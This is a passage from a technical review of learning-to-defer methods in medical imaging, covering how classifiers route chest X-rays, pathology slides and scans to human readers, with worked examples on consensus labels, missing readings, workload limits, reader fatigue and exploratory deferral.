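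The 99% for the colon slides is probably a poor measure of accuracy. One pathologist disagreed with the other two on about 21% of the images, and the three pathologists' error rates (9%, 12% and 1%) add up to 22%. These figures should match if the "truth" for each image is the majority's answer, because each split vote then counts as one error by one pathologist, and an image that all three misread counts as no error. If so, the pathologist with 99% accuracy almost always sided with the majority, and CL2DC learned to consult the one who agreed most with her colleagues. She may also be the best diagnostician, but these data can't confirm it. The chest X-ray results rely on a reference standard that radiologists adjudicated, which is stronger than a vote but may still contain errors that radiologists share.

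Even when readers' errors are independent, a reader's measured accuracy is inflated if her own vote helps decide the labels. Suppose three readers are each right on 80% of films, independently of one another, and their majority vote supplies the labels. The vote is right on 89.6% of films. By the formula above, a model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree with it on about 82%. But a reader disagrees with the vote only when both colleagues go against her, which happens on 16% of films, so her measured accuracy is 84%. The rule therefore ranks her above a model that makes half as many mistakes.

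Leaving her out of the vote solves this part of the problem. If three other independent readers of the same quality set the labels, she would score about 74% and the model would again be ahead, at 82%. Mozannar and colleagues' advice to keep the expert outside the group that sets the truth therefore has a measurable benefit. CROWDLAB's classifier may dilute each reader's influence on the consensus, but in both LECODU and CL2DC, training compares the experts with a consensus that includes their own labels.

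Shared errors are harder to deal with. If two of three readers miss the same faint patch, the classifier's prediction might still outweigh their labels, provided it was trained on similar patches with correct labels. If the readers usually miss such patches, the classifier will have learned to miss them too. If all three readers always miss them, as with the 50 hidden tuberculosis films described earlier, the readers and the classifier all agree on "no disease", so CROWDLAB will probably give these films high quality scores and they will pass the filter. The filter is more likely to discard films on which the readers disagree, although that disagreement is at least a sign that someone may be wrong.

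The deferral rule then makes the problem worse. The model and every expert match the consensus on the 50 films, so consulting an expert appears to gain nothing. A coverage target pushes the system to leave some films to the model, and these look like the safest ones to leave. A test set labeled by the same readers would count the model as correct on all of them.

*L2CU* (2026), a later system, learns the biases of different kinds of annotator and trains models to complement those annotators, instead of inferring clean labels. This preserves differences between readers that a consensus label would remove, but it cannot reveal a mistake that every reader makes.

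As in the earlier example, cultures for a random sample of films can expose such mistakes, but comparing the expert with the model requires a fairly large sample. Suppose a hospital obtains cultures for 100 randomly chosen films of one kind, on which the expert is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, with independent errors. The 10-point difference would then be about twice its standard error, just enough to suggest whether the expert or the model should read such films. The hospital would need a sample of similar size for each other kind of film it wants to compare them on.

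## Choosing among several readers with incomplete records

A radiology department has many readers, so its deferral rule must also decide who gets each film, a choice that CL2DC makes and LECODU leaves to chance. The best way to pick follows from the rule for a single expert. Let $e_j(x)$ be the probability that reader $j$ is right on images like $x$. The system finds the reader with the highest $e_j(x)$ and defers to that reader when

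$$\max_j e_j(x) \;\ge\; \max_k p_k(x).$$

Under this rule, adding a reader can never make the system worse. If the new reader is the best at some kind of film, the system improves on those films, and otherwise it sends that reader nothing.

The usual training method gives the network one "defer" output per reader. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate then becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\log s_y(x) \;-\; \sum_j \mathbf{1}[a_j=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer }j}(x),$$

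with an added term for every reader who was right on the image. Over many similar images, the shares that minimise the average loss are

$$s_k = \frac{p_k}{1+\sum_j e_j}, \qquad s_{\text{defer }j} = \frac{e_j}{1+\sum_j e_j}.$$

As with one expert, the largest share marks the best choice.

### Why more readers can weaken the classifier

In practice, adding readers can make the system less accurate. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace the problem to the denominator of these shares, which grows with every reader. Suppose the model gives a film class probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and each reader is right on 70% of such films. The model should classify the film itself. With one reader, the top class has a share of 0.47, the other class 0.12 and the reader 0.41. With eight readers, the top class has a share of 0.12, the other class 0.03 and each reader 0.11. The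 order is the same, but the gaps are much smaller, and a network trained on limited data can easily get them wrong.

On average, the loss for a film of this kind has one term that pushes the network toward the true diagnosis and 5.6 terms that push it toward deferring to the readers. The classifier therefore *underfits*, meaning that it fails to learn patterns that are in the training images.

Liu, Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated experts on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each expert was best at recognising five breeds of dog, fairly good at other breeds, and guessed on everything else. Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, even though each new expert was best at breeds the others knew less well. With separate yes-or-no questions in place of the shared softmax, the error rate rose from 45.8%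 to 66.6%. With a single expert, researchers had seen such underfitting only when the loss included a penalty for consulting the expert. The fixes for that case remove the effect of the penalty, so they do not help here.

One remedy, from Liu, Cao and colleagues, is to keep the term for only one reader, the one the network ranks highest among those who were right on the image. If nobody was right, there is no reader term. They call this PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". The choice is limited to correct readers because a tiny change in the network's weights can switch its top-ranked reader from one who was right to one who was wrong. The loss would then jump, and training by small steps would break down. With PiCCE, the denominator becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one reader is right, so it never exceeds 2. In the example with eight readers, if they err independently,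 the top class gets a share of 0.40, the other class 0.10 and the leading reader 0.35.

PiCCE provably finds the best rule if one reader is the most accurate and would also, when added to any group of colleagues, most increase the chance that somebody in the group is right. Readers with opposite habits can break this condition. Suppose half of the films of some kind show disease. A strict reader calls them all negative, a lenient one calls them all positive, and a third is right on 75% whether or not disease is present. The strict and lenient readers are each right only half the time, but one of them is right on every film. The average PiCCE loss is 2.77 if the network relies on those two and 2.82 if it favours the third reader, so training with softmax can favour the wrong readers. The version with separate questions would choose correctly here. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,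 so PiCCE can sometimes find the best rule without it. The example is extreme, but departments do have strict and lenient readers.

The medical tests used two image collections, MiceBone and Chaoyang. MiceBone contains 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone, sorted into three classes by the direction of the collagen fibres. Its eight experts are professional annotators, though the task is not a clinical diagnosis. For the Chaoyang colon slides, two experts are real pathologists, and the researchers simulated the rest with the same settings and independent errors. The table gives the system's error rate with the softmax loss, averaged over three runs.

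| Number of experts | MiceBone, standard | MiceBone, PiCCE | Chaoyang, standard | Chaoyang, PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

With the standard loss, the system also deferred more cases as experts were added. On MiceBone, its coverage fell from 61% to 44%, while PiCCE's fell from 69% to 61%.

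The trend is more believable than the Chaoyang error rates. The two pathologists were right on 87% and 91% of the slides, and another group's system, described below, was wrong on about 10% when it used the same two people. The paper does not explain how its system could be wrong on only 1%. PiCCE also did not fully solve the problem on Chaoyang. Its error rate still rose with softmax, although it fell from 1.5% to 1.0% with separate questions.

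### Predicting the answers an expert never gave

Both losses need every reader's answer on every training image, but hospital archives seldom have all of these answers. In the NIH chest X-ray collection used to test CL2DC, 22 radiologists shared 4,374 films. Three of them initially read each film, which makes about 13,000 initial readings. Having all 22 read every film would take about 96,000 readings, plus another 4,374 for each new radiologist.

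Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, fill the gaps in one expert's record with predictions before training the deferral rule, as Mozannar and Sontag did, but from far fewer readings. They assume that every image has a true label but that the expert has read only a few. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network to diagnose all the images from their true labels. Keep its internal description of each image, a list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike to the network.
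2. Train a small second model to predict from this description whether the expert will be right or wrong. It learns from the few images the expert has read, and also from unread ones. When it is confident about an unread image, it treats its own prediction as the answer and learns to repeat it on a heavily altered copy.
3. Use the second model to invent the missing readings. If it predicts that the expert would be right, enter the true label. If it predicts an error, enter one of the wrong classes at random.

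The random choice in step 3 loses information about which diseases the expert confuses. This doesn't affect Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, which doesn't use that information. It would matter for a system like LECODU, which combines an expert's actual answer with the model's.

Hemmer and colleagues tested the method for one finding, airspace opacity, on the real radiologist with the most readings in the NIH collection (2,350 films). With six readings per class, or twelve in all, three deferral methods reached about 99% of the accuracy they had with the radiologist's complete record, and were more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone. Simulated experts on everyday photographs gave similar results with six readings for each of 20 classes.

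With 8 to 40 readings, the method predicted when the radiologist would be right with an F-score of about 92%, weighted toward precision. Without step 1, the same technique applied directly to the films scored between 56% and 73%.

Twelve readings can still be too few to show where a good radiologist goes wrong. The next paper in this line of work reports that the same radiologist was 99% accurate on airspace opacity. At that rate, about nine in ten sets of twelve readings would contain no mistakes, and a model trained on such a set would learn only that the radiologist is right. That may be enough to come close to the full system's accuracy. The radiologist also served on the panels that set the reference standard for these films, which probably inflates the 99% figure.

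The larger danger is that the method treats a guess about a reader as if it were a long record. Suppose Dr A has read three films with a faint patch and was right on all three by chance. The second model may then add hundreds of correct readings of faint patches to her record, and the deferral rule cannot distinguish these from real ones. Step 1 can make this worse because its network is trained to keep features that help with the diagnosis. It may drop a feature, such as poor exposure, that affects Dr A's readings but not the diagnosis.

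Hemmer and colleagues checked whether invented readings widened differences in accuracy between groups of patients. The gap between men and women changed by an average of −1.5 to +0.3 percentage points, depending on the deferral method. Differences between age groups grew with all three methods, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic increase in bias, but the result for age deserves a larger test.

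### Missing readings as hidden variables

In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) object that if the missing readings are filled in first, any mistake carries over into the deferral rule. They estimate the missing readings and train the rule together, so each can be used to correct the other.

Their model treats the classifier as one more reader. For every image, it assumes that one of these parties is chosen to decide and that the chosen party's answer produces the true label. It treats two things as hidden variables: who should decide, and what the absent readers would have answered. A separate network imitates each reader. Training uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, as Dawid and Skene did, but here the true labels are known. The two steps are:

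1. **Expectation.** Use the current networks to estimate how probable each missing answer is. Then estimate how probable it is that each party should decide the image.
2. **Maximisation.** Train the deferral rule to reproduce the probabilities for who should decide. Train each reader's network on that reader's recorded and estimated answers, and the classifier on the true labels.

Let $g_m(x)$ be the probability with which the deferral rule currently chooses party $m$, and let $b_m$ be the probability that party $m$ gives to the true class. The probability that $m$ should decide is then roughly

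$$q_m(x) \;\propto\; g_m(x)\, b_m.$$

Suppose the rule is so far equally likely to choose the classifier, Dr A or Dr B, and the film shows tuberculosis. The classifier gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.60. Dr A read the film correctly, which counts as, say, 0.95 rather than 1, because the method adjusts recorded answers slightly to avoid probabilities of zero. Dr B never saw the film, and the network that imitates her gives tuberculosis 0.45. Dividing each value by their total of 2 gives the probabilities that the classifier, Dr A and Dr B should decide, which are 30%, 47.5% and 22.5%. The rule becomes more likely to choose Dr A on films like this one, but it can still choose Dr B, whose probability is based on an estimate that later rounds can revise.

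The model assumes that the true label came from whichever reader was chosen. The expectation step therefore also shifts a favoured reader's missing answers toward the true label, which may give an advantage to readers with many missing answers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three collections with recorded human readings, after deleting a random share of the readings. The chest X-ray test used the same NIH radiologist as Hemmer and colleagues. The Chaoyang tests used the same two real pathologists, and one test also included the third, who was 99% accurate. MiceBone's eight annotators were right on 79% to 88% of the test images. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. "Readers present" means training considers only the people who read each image, and "filled in first" is the better of two versions of Hemmer and colleagues' general approach.

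| Data and experts | Readings missing | Readers present | Filled in first | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one radiologist | 20% | 91.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Chaoyang, two pathologists | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| | 50% | 87.5 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| | 70% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Chaoyang, three pathologists | 50% | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.1 |
| MiceBone, eight annotators | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
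| | 50% | 80.3 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The hidden-variable method scored highest in every row. But with no readings missing, all the methods are the same, and they scored 89.5 for the two Chaoyang pathologists and 79.6 for MiceBone. Deleting 30% of the record therefore appeared to improve the system, which cannot be a benefit of having less information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the MiceBone annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images, so a complete record led the system to rely on the wrong person. With two simulated experts on everyday photographs, the scores fell as expected, from 75.4 with a complete record to 71.2 with 70% missing.

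On MiceBone, no method matched the best annotator when most images went to humans. The true labels for both MiceBone and Chaoyang come from a majority vote of the annotators, so the experts are again judged partly against their own labels.

Random deletion is probably an easier test than a real archive. If a department gives its difficult films to Dr A and its routine films to Dr B, the network that imitates Dr B learns only from routine films and may predict that she would do just as well on the difficult ones. The method also needs a network for every reader. On MiceBone, it took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours for the version that uses only the readers present. For large departments, the researchers suggest grouping readers with similar habits.

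### Limits on each reader's workload

The best rule does not account for workload. If Dr A is one percentage point more accurate than Dr B on every kind of film, the rule sends Dr A all the deferred films. Nguyen and colleagues note that radiologists usually earn a fixed salary, so the most accurate would do more work for the same pay. They cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he interpreted 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Overloading the best reader may also make the rule's estimate of her accuracy wrong, because that estimate was based on her work at a normal pace.

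A hospital could penalize sending cases to the busiest reader, but the right penalty is difficult to find. Nguyen and colleagues tried a related method that penalized missing a coverage target of 20%. One penalty weight gave 0% coverage, a larger one gave 100%, and searching between them did not work. Another common method ranks all the test cases and cuts the list at the desired coverage. A clinic cannot do this because it has to decide on each patient before the next ones arrive.

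Their own solution sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for every party, including the classifier. After each expectation step, the method finds the probabilities closest to $q_m(x)$ whose averages respect those limits. The result has a simple form,

$$\tilde q_m(x) \;\propto\; w_m\, q_m(x),$$

with one factor $w_m$ per party that applies to every image. Suppose Dr A should decide one film with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and Dr B is the only alternative. Dr A's average share is 75%. To bring it down to 50%, the method multiplies her probabilities by about 0.27 relative to Dr B's, and after rescaling they become 0.71 and 0.29. Dr A keeps the film on which she has the clearer advantage, and the other goes to Dr B.

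Tests with half of the Chaoyang readings missing show what an even workload costs.

| | Share to 91% pathologist | Share to 87% pathologist | Share to 99% pathologist | Share to classifier | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pathologists, no limits | 31% | 15% | – | 54% | 90.1% |
| Two pathologists, even workload | 25% | 20% | – | 55% | 89.7% |
| Three pathologists, no limits | 17% | 12% | 46% | 25% | 97.4% |
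| Three pathologists, even workload | 26% | 23% | 26% | 24% | 96.4% |

Dividing the work evenly among three pathologists lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points compared with setting no workload limits. The experts here are recorded readings, so this comparison doesn't account for fatigue. If reading 46% of all the slides lowered the best pathologist's accuracy by as little as 2.3 points, the advantage of having no limits would disappear.

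On MiceBone, an even workload made the system more accurate. Annotator 534 had the best training record, at 86.59%, barely ahead of annotator 966 at 86.54%. On the test images, however, annotator 534 was right 84.5% of the time and annotator 966 was right 87.6% of the time. A rule that gives all the work to the annotator with the best training record can therefore lose about three percentage points of accuracy, and spreading the work reduces that risk.

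### Handing over part of an image

A radiologist may need to correct only one blurred edge of a tumour outline, so *DeferredSeg* applies the deferral rule to each pixel. It starts with a network that outlines structures, in most tests a general medical model called MedSAM, and adds one routing output for the model and one for each expert. At each pixel, training raises the routing probability of the model if it was right and of each expert who was right, and lowers that of each expert who was wrong. In use, each pixel goes to the model or expert with the highest output.

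Deciding pixel by pixel whether to defer could scatter the deferred pixels across the image, so a second small network learns a smoother map of the areas to hand over. Training penalises differences between this map and the routing outputs, as well as deferral in general. With several experts, training also penalises an expert's average share if it goes outside set limits. This penalty is looser than Nguyen and colleagues' constraint, and in the test on liver scans, one of three experts still received almost all the deferred pixels.

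The first group of tests used simulated experts whose accuracy was set separately for pixels inside the structure, outside it and along its boundary. The strongest expert was right on 92%, 98% and 98% of these pixels, respectively. The Dice score, which runs from 0 to 100, measured overlap with the reference outline. On prostate scans, MedSAM adapted to the task scored 86.2 alone and 97.1 with one simulated expert. On liver tumours, the score rose from 59.2 to 91.0, although the system deferred only 0.5% of the pixels to the expert. A rival method that replaced uncertain patches with the same expert's outline scored 65.4 on the tumours.

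The second group used outlines that real clinicians had drawn earlier, and the gains were much smaller.

| Structure | Model alone | With one clinician | With three clinicians | Pixels deferred (one / three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc and cup (Chaksu) | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 2.0% / 3.1% |
| Brain growth (QUBIQ) | 83.2 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 1.3% / 3.4% |
| Prostate (QUBIQ) | 94.8 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 1.3% / 7.9% |
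| Kidney (CURVAS) | 90.7 | 94.5 | 95.8 | 3.2% / 5.9% |
| Liver (CURVAS) | 93.1 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 1.6% / 5.3% |

The QUBIQ results are the most independent, because the reference outlines came from clinicians other than the experts. For Chaksu and CURVAS, the experts' outlines helped form the reference. However, the QUBIQ results are based on only 39 brain images and 55 prostate images. On the prostate images, overlap improved, but the share of the prostate that the system found fell from 96.2% to 93.7% with one clinician and 92.8% with three.

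More experts did not always help here either. In a test on prostate scans with simulated experts of differing strengths, the score was 95.2 with one expert, 94.1 with two, 96.0 with three and 96.9 with five. *DeferredSeg* suggests that two experts whose strengths don't complement each other make the routing ambiguous. The cause is probably not quite the one that Liu, Cao and colleagues describe, since the method has separate outputs for the outline and the routing, and extra experts compete only for the routing.

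The small percentages of deferred pixels are a poor guide to how much time a clinician would save. Half a percent of an image 1,024 pixels wide and high is about 5,000 pixels. Most of them lie along a boundary that is hard to see, and the clinician has to study the surrounding tissue to place it. In all these tests, the clinicians had outlined whole structures in advance, and the system copied their labels for the deferred pixels. Nobody has yet measured how accurately or how fast a clinician corrects only those pixels.

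## Readers who are new to the system or whose accuracy changes

Every rule described so far learns how particular readers perform, and nearly all assume that the same readers will be on duty and as accurate as before. But hospital staff take leave, change jobs and cover for one another, and even the same reader may be more accurate at eight in the morning than at noon.

A deferral rule learned for one reader can work badly for another when staff rotate. Suppose a model is right on 85% of films with a dense shadow and 75% of films with a faint patch. Dr A is right on 95% of the dense films and 60% of the faint ones, so the rule learns to send her the dense films and leave the faint ones to the model. Dr C, who is right on 80% of the dense films and 90% of the faint ones, then covers her leave. If the rule stays the same, Dr C reads the films on which the model is more accurate, and the model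 reads those on which Dr C is more accurate.

| Who decides | Errors on 100 dense films | Errors on 100 faint films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Dr A's rule with Dr A | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Dr A's rule with Dr C | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| A rule fitted to Dr C | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Dr C is the better reader overall, but under Dr A's rule the hospital makes more mistakes than the model would alone, because the rule sends Dr C the films she reads worse than the model and leaves the model the films she reads better.

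### Adapting to a new reader from a few answers

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, point out that earlier methods would require a hospital to train a new system each time a radiologist joined the staff. Their deferral rule instead takes the reader on duty as a second input, so it compares the model with that particular reader.

The system learns about the reader from a *context set*, a small collection of images with known answers that the reader has also labelled. A radiologist could provide one by reading a few archived films before her shift. Tailor and colleagues tried two ways of using it:

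1. Train the rule on many readers' answers, so that it describes an average reader. When a new reader arrives, continue the training briefly on her context set.
2. Train a second network to turn each item in the context set (the image, the true answer and the reader's answer) into a list of numbers, and average these lists into one description of the reader. The rule receives this description along with each new image, so a new reader needs no further training.

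A refinement of the second method gives more weight to past images that resemble the current one. A reader with poor overall accuracy may still be the right choice for an image if she did well on similar ones.

In a small test on artificial data, three simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, an average of about 59%. A rule fitted to the average expert deferred too often to the worst expert and not often enough to the best. The second method never deferred to the worst expert and sent the best one every case from the group on which the model did no better than chance.

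The medical test used skin images in seven diagnostic categories, with 140 images in each context set. Each simulated expert was always right about one diagnosis. On the other six, the expert gave the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed. Ten experts supplied the training answers, and five of them took part in the test alongside five new ones. Both methods beat a rule fitted to the average expert, and the second did better than the first. The advantage was largest when $p$ was 0.1 and shrank as the experts became more alike.

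At $p = 0.1$, an expert is right less than a quarter of the time on six of the seven diagnoses, which is unlike any dermatologist. The Thai radiologists differed mainly in how readily they reported disease, and nobody knows how well a context set would capture such a difference.

A set of 140 images also contains few examples of rare diseases. If a disease makes up 2% of cases, a random set of that size would include about three examples on average, and one set in 17 would include none. A reader who is right on only half of such images has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

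More images would not help if the hospital chose them badly. If Dr A's warm-up films all show dense shadows, the rule may apply her 95% accuracy on them to all tuberculosis cases and start sending her films with faint patches. If the "known" answers come from colleagues who overlook the same patches she does, her misses will be counted as correct.

When a reader had no context set, the second method left nearly 99% of cases to the model. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, since the system knows nothing about the reader. That judgment seems too generous, because a hospital that relies on deferral to catch the model's mistakes would lose almost all of that protection whenever a new reader came on duty. Their other suggestion, to treat an unknown reader as an average one, looks better for a department whose readers are mostly competent.

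Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer (EA-L2D), which Joshua Strong and colleagues introduced in 2025, describes readers more simply. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), it uses the context set to make a Bayesian estimate of the reader's accuracy on each class. Such an estimate starts from a prior belief and adjusts it by counting the reader's right and wrong answers. Suppose the prior belief is that readers recognise 80% of melanomas, and it carries as much weight as ten readings. A new reader who recognises all of their first three melanomas then has an estimated accuracy of $(8+3)/(10+3)$, or 85%, rather than 100%. One who misses all three is estimated at 62%.

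Strong and colleagues tested EA-L2D on four collections of medical images (skin, breast ultrasound, scan slices showing organs, and blood cells) and two of everyday images. Where experts differed greatly from one another, they reported gains of 1% to 16% over the next best method for experts seen in training and 4% to 28% for new ones. Any method that adapts to the individual has an advantage in such settings. A single figure per class also hides differences within the class, so a reader who recognises dense tuberculosis but misses faint tuberculosis gets one number for both.

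The same team later reported that methods for new readers can perform worse when a reader is unlike those in training. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, attribute this to networks that receive the information about each class in a fixed position. Such a network can learn a shortcut about, say, readers who are good at melanoma, when it should learn to defer whenever the reader is good at the disease the image seems to show. Renumbering the diseases doesn't change that general rule, and the team's new design builds in this symmetry.

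*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training altogether by using conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible diagnoses for each image. The system sends ambiguous images to the expert who looks most suitable on a small assessment set. It matched or outperformed learned rules when data were scarce, using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. A hospital could add a reader by assessing her once, but the paper leaves changes in a reader's accuracy to future work.

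### How accuracy changes over a day and a week

An assessment of a reader's accuracy may be out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Among 1,000 women without cancer, that would mean about 283 false alarms instead of 173. Specificity could have fallen without the radiologists becoming worse readers. If they had only become more willing to report cancer, they would also have found more of it.

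A 1997 study by Cowley and Gale gives clearer evidence of fatigue. By Zhang and colleagues' account of the study, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% as they read 100 mammograms in a row.

The evidence on the working week comes from trainees. According to Mou and colleagues, Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less alike over each day. They became more alike again around midday, perhaps because of the lunch break, but this recovery was weaker toward the end of the week.

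This study measured how much the texts overlapped, which is only loosely related to diagnostic accuracy. A supervisor can reverse a diagnosis by deleting only the word "no" before "pneumothorax", while one who dislikes a resident's style may rewrite an entire report that was correct. Supervisors may also correct less when they are tired.

### A deferral rule that follows the clock

Mou and colleagues compare the expert with the model as usual, but let the expert's accuracy vary with time. The model's accuracy stays fixed, since the disease looks the same at any hour. Suppose the model is right on 80% of some kind of film, and Dr A is right on 90% in the morning and 74% in the late afternoon. Her average is 82%, so an ordinary rule defers these films to her all day and makes 36 errors on 100 morning and 100 afternoon films. A rule that gives the afternoon films to the model makes 30. Accounting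 for time helps only if the expert's accuracy crosses the model's. If Dr A's fell only to 84%, both rules would defer every film to her.

Mou and colleagues built two versions of the rule. The first has a separate "defer" output for each time slot. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. It also takes as input whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome.

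They tested both on CheXpert's chest X-rays with a simulated expert whose accuracy rose and fell in the same pattern as that of the residents' reports. One set of tests used the pattern for residents in general, and another used the pattern for those in the emergency department. The table gives the AUC of the whole system, averaged over 14 findings. If the rule deferred a film to the expert, the system's score for that film was the expert's yes or no. Otherwise, it was the model's probability.

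| Residents' pattern and training | Ordinary rule | One output per time slot | Memory of past correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, one model per weekday | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| General, one model for the week | 0.791 | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| Emergency, one model per weekday | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Emergency, one model for the week | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.795 |

Both versions clearly beat the ordinary rule, but the researchers had exaggerated the drift. They first scaled the pattern so that the expert's accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 88.5% over the week. Those limits came from three real radiologists, but they reflect the difference between hard and easy findings rather than between tired and fresh readers. Even this 19-point swing was too small to change the deferral decisions. The researchers therefore doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied those within a day by six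 for the general pattern and three for the emergency one, which made the expert perfect at some hours and no better than chance at others.

Mou and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. It shows that the method can follow an expert whose accuracy changes a lot. The same experiment suggests that an ordinary rule would do about as well for a radiologist whose accuracy drops a few points from fatigue.

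The memory added nothing to the chest X-ray results, and a test on everyday photographs helps explain why. Of 2,571 real annotators, 18 had dropped by more than 10 percentage points in accuracy within a session. The researchers picked three of these and made the simulated experts follow their accuracy. The version with memory scored 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than the ordinary rule. Withholding all feedback about the expert's correctness lowered its score by at most 0.36 points, because the network had learned the daily pattern in training. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that pattern, adding 0.20 to 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop that lasted five images.

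In a hospital, feedback would often come too late to track fatigue. When the researchers passed on outcomes only every ten images, the largest benefit from feedback fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points. The lab culture that revealed Dr A's mistake took weeks. By then the system might learn that she tends to read badly on Friday afternoons, but not that she was tired on that Friday.

### When deferral itself tires the reader

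In Mou and colleagues' experiments, the expert tires at the same rate whatever the system does. Zhang and colleagues' system, called FALCON, assumes that each deferred case tires the reader a little more. After a short warm-up, the reader's accuracy depends on $\rho$, the number of cases deferred so far in the session:

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho - \rho_{\text{half}})}}.$$

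The reader's accuracy falls from near $w_{\text{peak}}$ toward $w_{\text{base}}$, is halfway down after $\rho_{\text{half}}$ deferred cases, and falls faster if $k$ is larger. With a peak of 95%, a base of 65%, a halfway point of 40 cases and $k = 0.1$, the reader is right on 91% of cases after 20 deferrals, 80% after 40 and 69% after 60. Only deferred cases count toward fatigue, and the count returns to zero for the next session.

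When a reader's accuracy falls as she reads more cases, comparing her with the model one case at a time is no longer the best rule. Suppose she is right on 95% of the first 40 cases she receives and 70% after that. A session starts with 40 films on which the model is right 90% of the time, followed by 40 on which it is right 60% of the time. The case-by-case rule defers all 80 films, because the reader is more accurate than the model throughout, and the system makes 14 errors. If the system instead uses the model for the first 40, the reader is still 95% accurate on the second 40, and the system makes six errors.

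FALCON has no information about upcoming films, but it can learn when the small gain from deferring a film now does not justify leaving the reader more tired for later ones. It learns by reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final decision and penalties that keep the number of deferrals within set limits.

The medical tests used the Chaoyang colon slides and the MiceBone images, but simulated readers replaced the real pathologists and annotators. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

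| Method | Colon slides | Mouse bone |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's joint training | 83.24 | 84.61 |
| Madras and colleagues' approach | 83.15 | 84.58 |
| Tailor and colleagues' context sets | 82.65 | 83.96 |
| EA-L2D | 82.39 | 84.59 |
| FALCON | 84.13 | 86.08 |

FALCON beat the best rival by 0.9 points on the colon slides and 1.5 on the bone images. The two methods designed for new readers did no better than Mozannar and Sontag's, which does not adapt. A context set reflects how a reader performed when she answered it, but these readers' accuracy fell during the session.

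FALCON had the advantage of training on the same family of fatigue curves that produced the test readers. Zhang and colleagues also tested it, without retraining, on a simulated reader who followed the 1997 mammography curve, and it again beat the other methods. That curve comes from real radiologists, but the researchers applied it to colon slides, and the individual mistakes were still random.

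On everyday photographs, when the simulated reader's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, combining reader and model was no better than using one of them alone. The simulation probably explains this, because the reader's errors do not depend on the image, so a reader who never tires has no particular strengths for a deferral rule to use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard cases probably tire people more than easy ones, but FALCON counts all cases equally. It also does not account for whatever else the radiologist has done that day.

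### Readers the system has stopped consulting

FALCON assumes that readers start every session afresh, so it treats their recovery as known. A system that relies on observed mistakes has a harder problem, because it gets data on a reader's accuracy only from the cases it defers. Suppose Dr A's accuracy on one kind of film falls to 70% after the hospital buys a new scanner. The model is right on 80% of these films, so the system stops sending them to her. She gets used to the scanner and would now be right on 90%, but her record still shows 70%. The hospital makes ten more errors per 100 such films than it would if she read them, and the system's data don't show this.

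The opposite mistake, overrating her, can correct itself because the system keeps sending her films and her errors accumulate in the record, provided that somebody later establishes the truth. Left alone, such a system therefore tends to drift toward using its experts too little. Mou and colleagues warn that human oversight shrinks when the model takes over more cases, and want experts to remain able to override it. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual staff.

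As a remedy, they suggest occasionally deferring a case just to see how the expert does. They borrow the idea from *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), which studies systems where the available experts and their reliability may change from one round to the next.

Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 of these films a year and sends Dr A one in 20, chosen at random. If she is still right only 70% of the time, the 50 exploratory films produce about five more wrong diagnoses than the model would have made. If she has recovered to 90%, she will be right on about 18 of the first 20. A reader at 70% would do that well only about 4% of the time. This result justifies sending her more films, which will soon show whether she is better than the model, though it does not prove it alone. Her first 20 films are drawn from about 400, so if the hospital then resumes regular deferral to her,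 it avoids about 60 errors on the remaining 600.

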